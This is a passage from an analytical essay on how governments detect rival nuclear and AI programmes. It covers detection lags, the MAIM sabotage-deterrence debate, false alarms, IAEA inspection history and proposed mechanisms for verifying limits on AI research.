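The detection delay depended mostly on the source of the evidence. Debris from an atmospheric nuclear test drifts abroad within days, and a spy can copy a decision soon after someone writes it down. Outsiders who had neither kind of evidence usually took years to detect a program.

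Even a short delay in detection leaves time for confusion. Foreign Policy reports that eleven days after the Soviet test, the CIA's director could tell President Truman only of "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific.

In the German case, outsiders were slow to learn that a program had stopped. A detection lag can therefore cause a false alarm as well as a missed warning.

### What a delay costs when research speeds up

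Suppose outsiders' information about a developer is L months old, and research there has since run at f times its old pace. In that time, the developer has made as much progress as it would have made in f × L months at the old pace. With illustrative values of L = 9 and f = 3, outsiders are behind by 27 months of progress at the old pace. To be no further behind than they were before the speed-up, they would have to cut their lag from nine months to three.

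If outsiders' information is nine months old, it contains no sign of a speed-up that began more recently. Suppose the pace of progress rose steadily over those nine months to three times its old level. It would have averaged twice the old pace, so outsiders would be 18 months behind, measured in progress at the old pace, while believing they were nine months behind.

### Deterring a rival by threatening sabotage

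The 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, described a form of deterrence that depends on short detection delays. It argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, before the project succeeded. The great power would use cyberattacks or, at worst, missiles. Governments that expected this would be less likely to try to build superintelligence. The paper called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Its main example of a project worth stopping is one in which AI systems do all the research on the next AI systems.

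A government can use this threat sensibly only if it knows how far its rival has got. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that it often wouldn't know. A government that mostly watched chips and data centres could miss a better algorithm. Arnold's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it had needed much less infrastructure than its American rivals. Progress may also come in bursts too quick for spies to report in time, and many laboratories are harder to watch than one. Spying could itself provoke a rival, since an agent who can measure progress may also be able to steal the technology.

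Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed detections. American officials might attack after seeing China stockpile advanced chips, when China was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might overlook a powerful new design and do nothing.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely. They reply to Arnold that any race to superintelligence carries these dangers, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They think MAIM would reduce the dangers because governments would discuss what they could not tolerate, start with mild sabotage and press for inspections. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that fully automated research might lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections this would take months to years, which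 would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt" it.

They are right that the danger doesn't depend on MAIM. The United States needed no such doctrine to invade Iraq in 2003 over weapons programs that did not exist. But this doesn't answer Arnold's doubt about whether the threat would work. A government that can't tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones will sometimes attack an ordinary one and sometimes let a dangerous one finish, so a rival that knows this has less reason to hold back.

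Whether "months to years" is long enough depends on the lag. Let T be the number of months that automated research would need to produce superintelligence, and D the number a government takes to act once it knows. The time left to stop the project is

T − L − D

This example again uses L = 9. It sets D at four months, about the time between when the Japanese police identified sarin near Aum's compound and the date they set for their raid. The government then has 23 months left if T is 36 but is a month too late if T is 12, although both values of T count as "months to years".

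A well-placed spy could make L much smaller. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI laboratories "remarkably lax". Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives this as a reason to expect that China could follow technical work inside American projects. Delaney also lists not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that might suit a supporter of MAIM. With weaker security, rivals could see more and could use cyberattacks where they might otherwise need missiles.

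Delaney estimates about a 25 percent chance that MAIM would delay AI by at least six months. He gets this figure by multiplying a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then resort to sabotage, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down.

Good spies might not be enough for a government to respond quickly, since Moscow took eleven months after getting the British report to order even a feasibility study. Soviet agents also had definite facts to copy, such as the design of a bomb, whereas even people inside an AI company may not have settled how fast its research is moving.

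Accurate observation doesn't always calm a rivalry. According to Burr, Soviet leaders wanted to keep their 1949 nuclear test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own weapons work. The Americans detected the test, and it became one of the reasons NSC 68 called for massive military spending.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds a circularity in the plan. Its supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will make rivals accept inspections. But the threat is weak unless governments can see when a rival has crossed the line, and they may need inspections to see that. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with spying and add inspections later, which avoids the problem only if spying works well enough at the start. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, for example at making advanced chips or gathering them in data centres.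 Outsiders could watch for these activities more easily, but some of AI's benefits would arrive later.

### How much harm a false alarm does

The 111 false alerts before the Soviet test of 1949 did little harm, because the air force responded to an alert by collecting more samples.

False alarms matter much more if the response is sabotage. Suppose a government reviews its rival's projects every month, and each review has a 2 percent chance of wrongly finding a dangerous one. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is 1 − 0.98⁶⁰, or about 70 percent. Starting with mild measures, as Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, would limit the damage unless the rival retaliated with something worse.

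Sabotage can also make a program harder to see. In 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, and Iraqi officials later told inspectors that this was why they had decided to enrich uranium in secret. They had an obvious motive for blaming Israel, and Davis and Kay say Iraq's real intentions for the reactor remain unknown. But the timing fits, since the electromagnetic enrichment work began the next year. If the officials were telling the truth, the raid helped turn a program with a visible reactor into one that outsiders missed for nine years.

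An attacker with incomplete intelligence can still do a lot of damage, but it will probably leave some sites standing. On the eve of the 1991 war, the American target list included only two Iraqi nuclear sites. Inspectors eventually found more than 20, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The Americans did destroy the main enrichment plant, at Tarmiya, partly by luck. They had taken it for a possible centrifuge or missile plant, and a plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at it. Hundreds of people then rushed to carry out equipment, which showed the Americans how important the plant was. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991) reported that they never attacked Furat, another nuclear site, because they thought it was an ordinary factory.

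Large AI data centres would be easier to find. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that they are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily. But 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it, because companies sometimes keep their rental deals secret. An attacker could destroy all the large ones without knowing which mattered, but that would mean attacking much of the rival's economy.

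### What inspectors can find

The alternative to guessing from outside is inspection. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how compliance is verified under three kinds of agreement: treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, limits on American and Soviet (later Russian) arsenals, and bans on nuclear tests. For each kind, the strongest verification system in wide use has had no known major failure.

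Some of these systems have been tried harder than others. A network of about 300 stations detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. Under the three arms treaties with extensive inspections, there has been only one accusation of serious secret cheating. The United States accused Russia of developing and testing a missile banned by one of the treaties, 26 years after that treaty came into force. The Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more power to look for secret nuclear work, is "nearly untested" at finding secret weapons programs because almost no country is known to have pursued a bomb while under it.

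Inspection works best at declared sites, where inspectors can calculate their chance of detecting cheating. Analysts searching photographs for a hidden factory seldom have such a reliable figure. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the theft of the most sensitive material. Suppose a country has removed material from 5 percent of a very large number of containers. If inspectors measure n containers at random, and a measurement always reveals a loss, their chance of missing all the affected containers is 0.95ⁿ. Measuring 45 containers gives them a 90 percent chance of finding at least one with missing material, and measuring 59 gives them a 95 percent chance.

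The IAEA did much worse at finding undeclared sites. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret nuclear facilities while under its ordinary safeguards. Iraq developed its enrichment machines at Tuwaitha, where the agency was inspecting two reactors. The inspectors were there to check declared nuclear material, not to search the other buildings. The IAEA could call for special inspections but had never done so, and its policy was not to work with intelligence agencies.

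Baker collects experts' explanations for this gap. The negotiators who designed the safeguards thought intelligence agencies would find and report any secret plant, and that most countries would find it too difficult to build everything they needed. They also thought governments would refuse to let inspectors go wherever they liked, and they knew of no good way to search for hidden plants.

The inspectors who exposed Iraq's program in 1991 had much stronger powers, which Iraq had accepted after losing the war. Even so, their early attempts to see the hidden equipment failed because Iraq had at least six hours' notice each time. On 28 June a team arrived unannounced at a military compound at Al Fallujah. Guards kept the team out but let some members climb a water tower, from which they saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the compound and photographed the convoy,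 and Iraqi security forces fired at them. The trucks were carrying parts of the enrichment machines, and Iraq soon admitted to the program. Tarmiya had only 8 of its planned 70 machines running, but the full set was designed to produce enough uranium for one or two bombs a year.

Afterwards the IAEA began using powers it had neglected, such as testing environmental samples for traces of nuclear work, and many countries accepted the Additional Protocol. The agency still learns about suspicious sites mainly from national intelligence services, so inspection has not replaced inference. Inspectors can check whether the services guessed correctly. Inspections also seem to improve the guesses, since Bollfrass found that estimates were more accurate where inspections were stricter.

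### Twenty-eight ways to check AI research

Scher considers how governments could verify an agreement to restrict research on more capable AI. He lists 28 mechanisms: 8 for finding covert projects, 12 for monitoring known organisations, 5 for checking how declared chips are used, and 3 for stopping dangerous models and methods from being developed or spreading. He acknowledges that five of the 28 are not verification in the usual sense, such as having leaders declare publicly that breaking the rules is a serious offence.

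All 28 have only been proposed as ways to verify an international limit on AI research, but many have been used in other fields. The table combines Scher's main examples with Baker's findings.

| Method | Record elsewhere | Prospects for AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Checking declared sites | Proven for nuclear material and missiles | Baker proposes it for AI chips |
| Searching for undeclared sites | Early nuclear safeguards failed, and the stronger powers are nearly untested | Secret data centres are the hardest problem |
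| Rewarding whistleblowers | An American financial regulator has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010 | Easy to start |
| Full-time inspectors on site | Every American nuclear power plant has had them since 1978 | Proposed |
| Short-notice inspections anywhere | The chemical weapons treaty allows them, but no country has ever demanded one | Proposed |
| Signed statements from staff | American executives must certify their companies' accounts | Easy to start, but weak against a skilled cheat |
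| Lie detectors | The CIA requires them, but scientists have not established that they are reliable | At best a reason to investigate further |
| Using AI to review code | Companies already use it to find bugs | Inspectors would need proof that no code escaped review |
| Monitoring what chips are doing | Cloud companies use it to catch unauthorised cryptocurrency mining | Needs much more research |
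| Letting chips run only approved models | Similar locks on digital media have a poor record | Needs much more research |

Secret data centres would become a bigger problem as AI improved, because a covert project would then need only chips, not scarce human experts who might reveal it.

As a partial remedy, Scher suggests that inspectors could review the code for all large training runs on declared chips and look for methods that were not known before the agreement. A covert group might invent such a method with a few hidden chips, but the group couldn't use it on the world's largest computers without risking discovery.

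Measuring the speed of permitted research is in one way easier than catching forbidden research, because everyone knows where the leading companies are, and inspectors have done best at known sites. But nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and nobody has an equally good measure of research speed. After METR's visit to Anthropic, the range of possible speed-ups was still wide, though the visit reduced the lag in outsiders' information to weeks.

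Baker is cautiously optimistic about verifying rules on AI training that needs very large numbers of specialised chips. He thinks most of the foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to ones that nuclear inspectors have already overcome. Developers would first need affordable ways to let inspectors check chips without exposing company secrets, which are not ready yet. He also recommends starting with an incomplete verification system that governments can expand quickly, because all the strongest nuclear verification systems grew out of weaker ones.

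Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that tools for detecting nuclear programs improve in bursts after a shock, while commercial demand steadily improves technologies that also help hide those programs. For example, countries began accepting the IAEA's ordinary safeguards in the early 1970s, but the Additional Protocol came into use only in the late 1990s, after Iraq had shown what those safeguards could miss.
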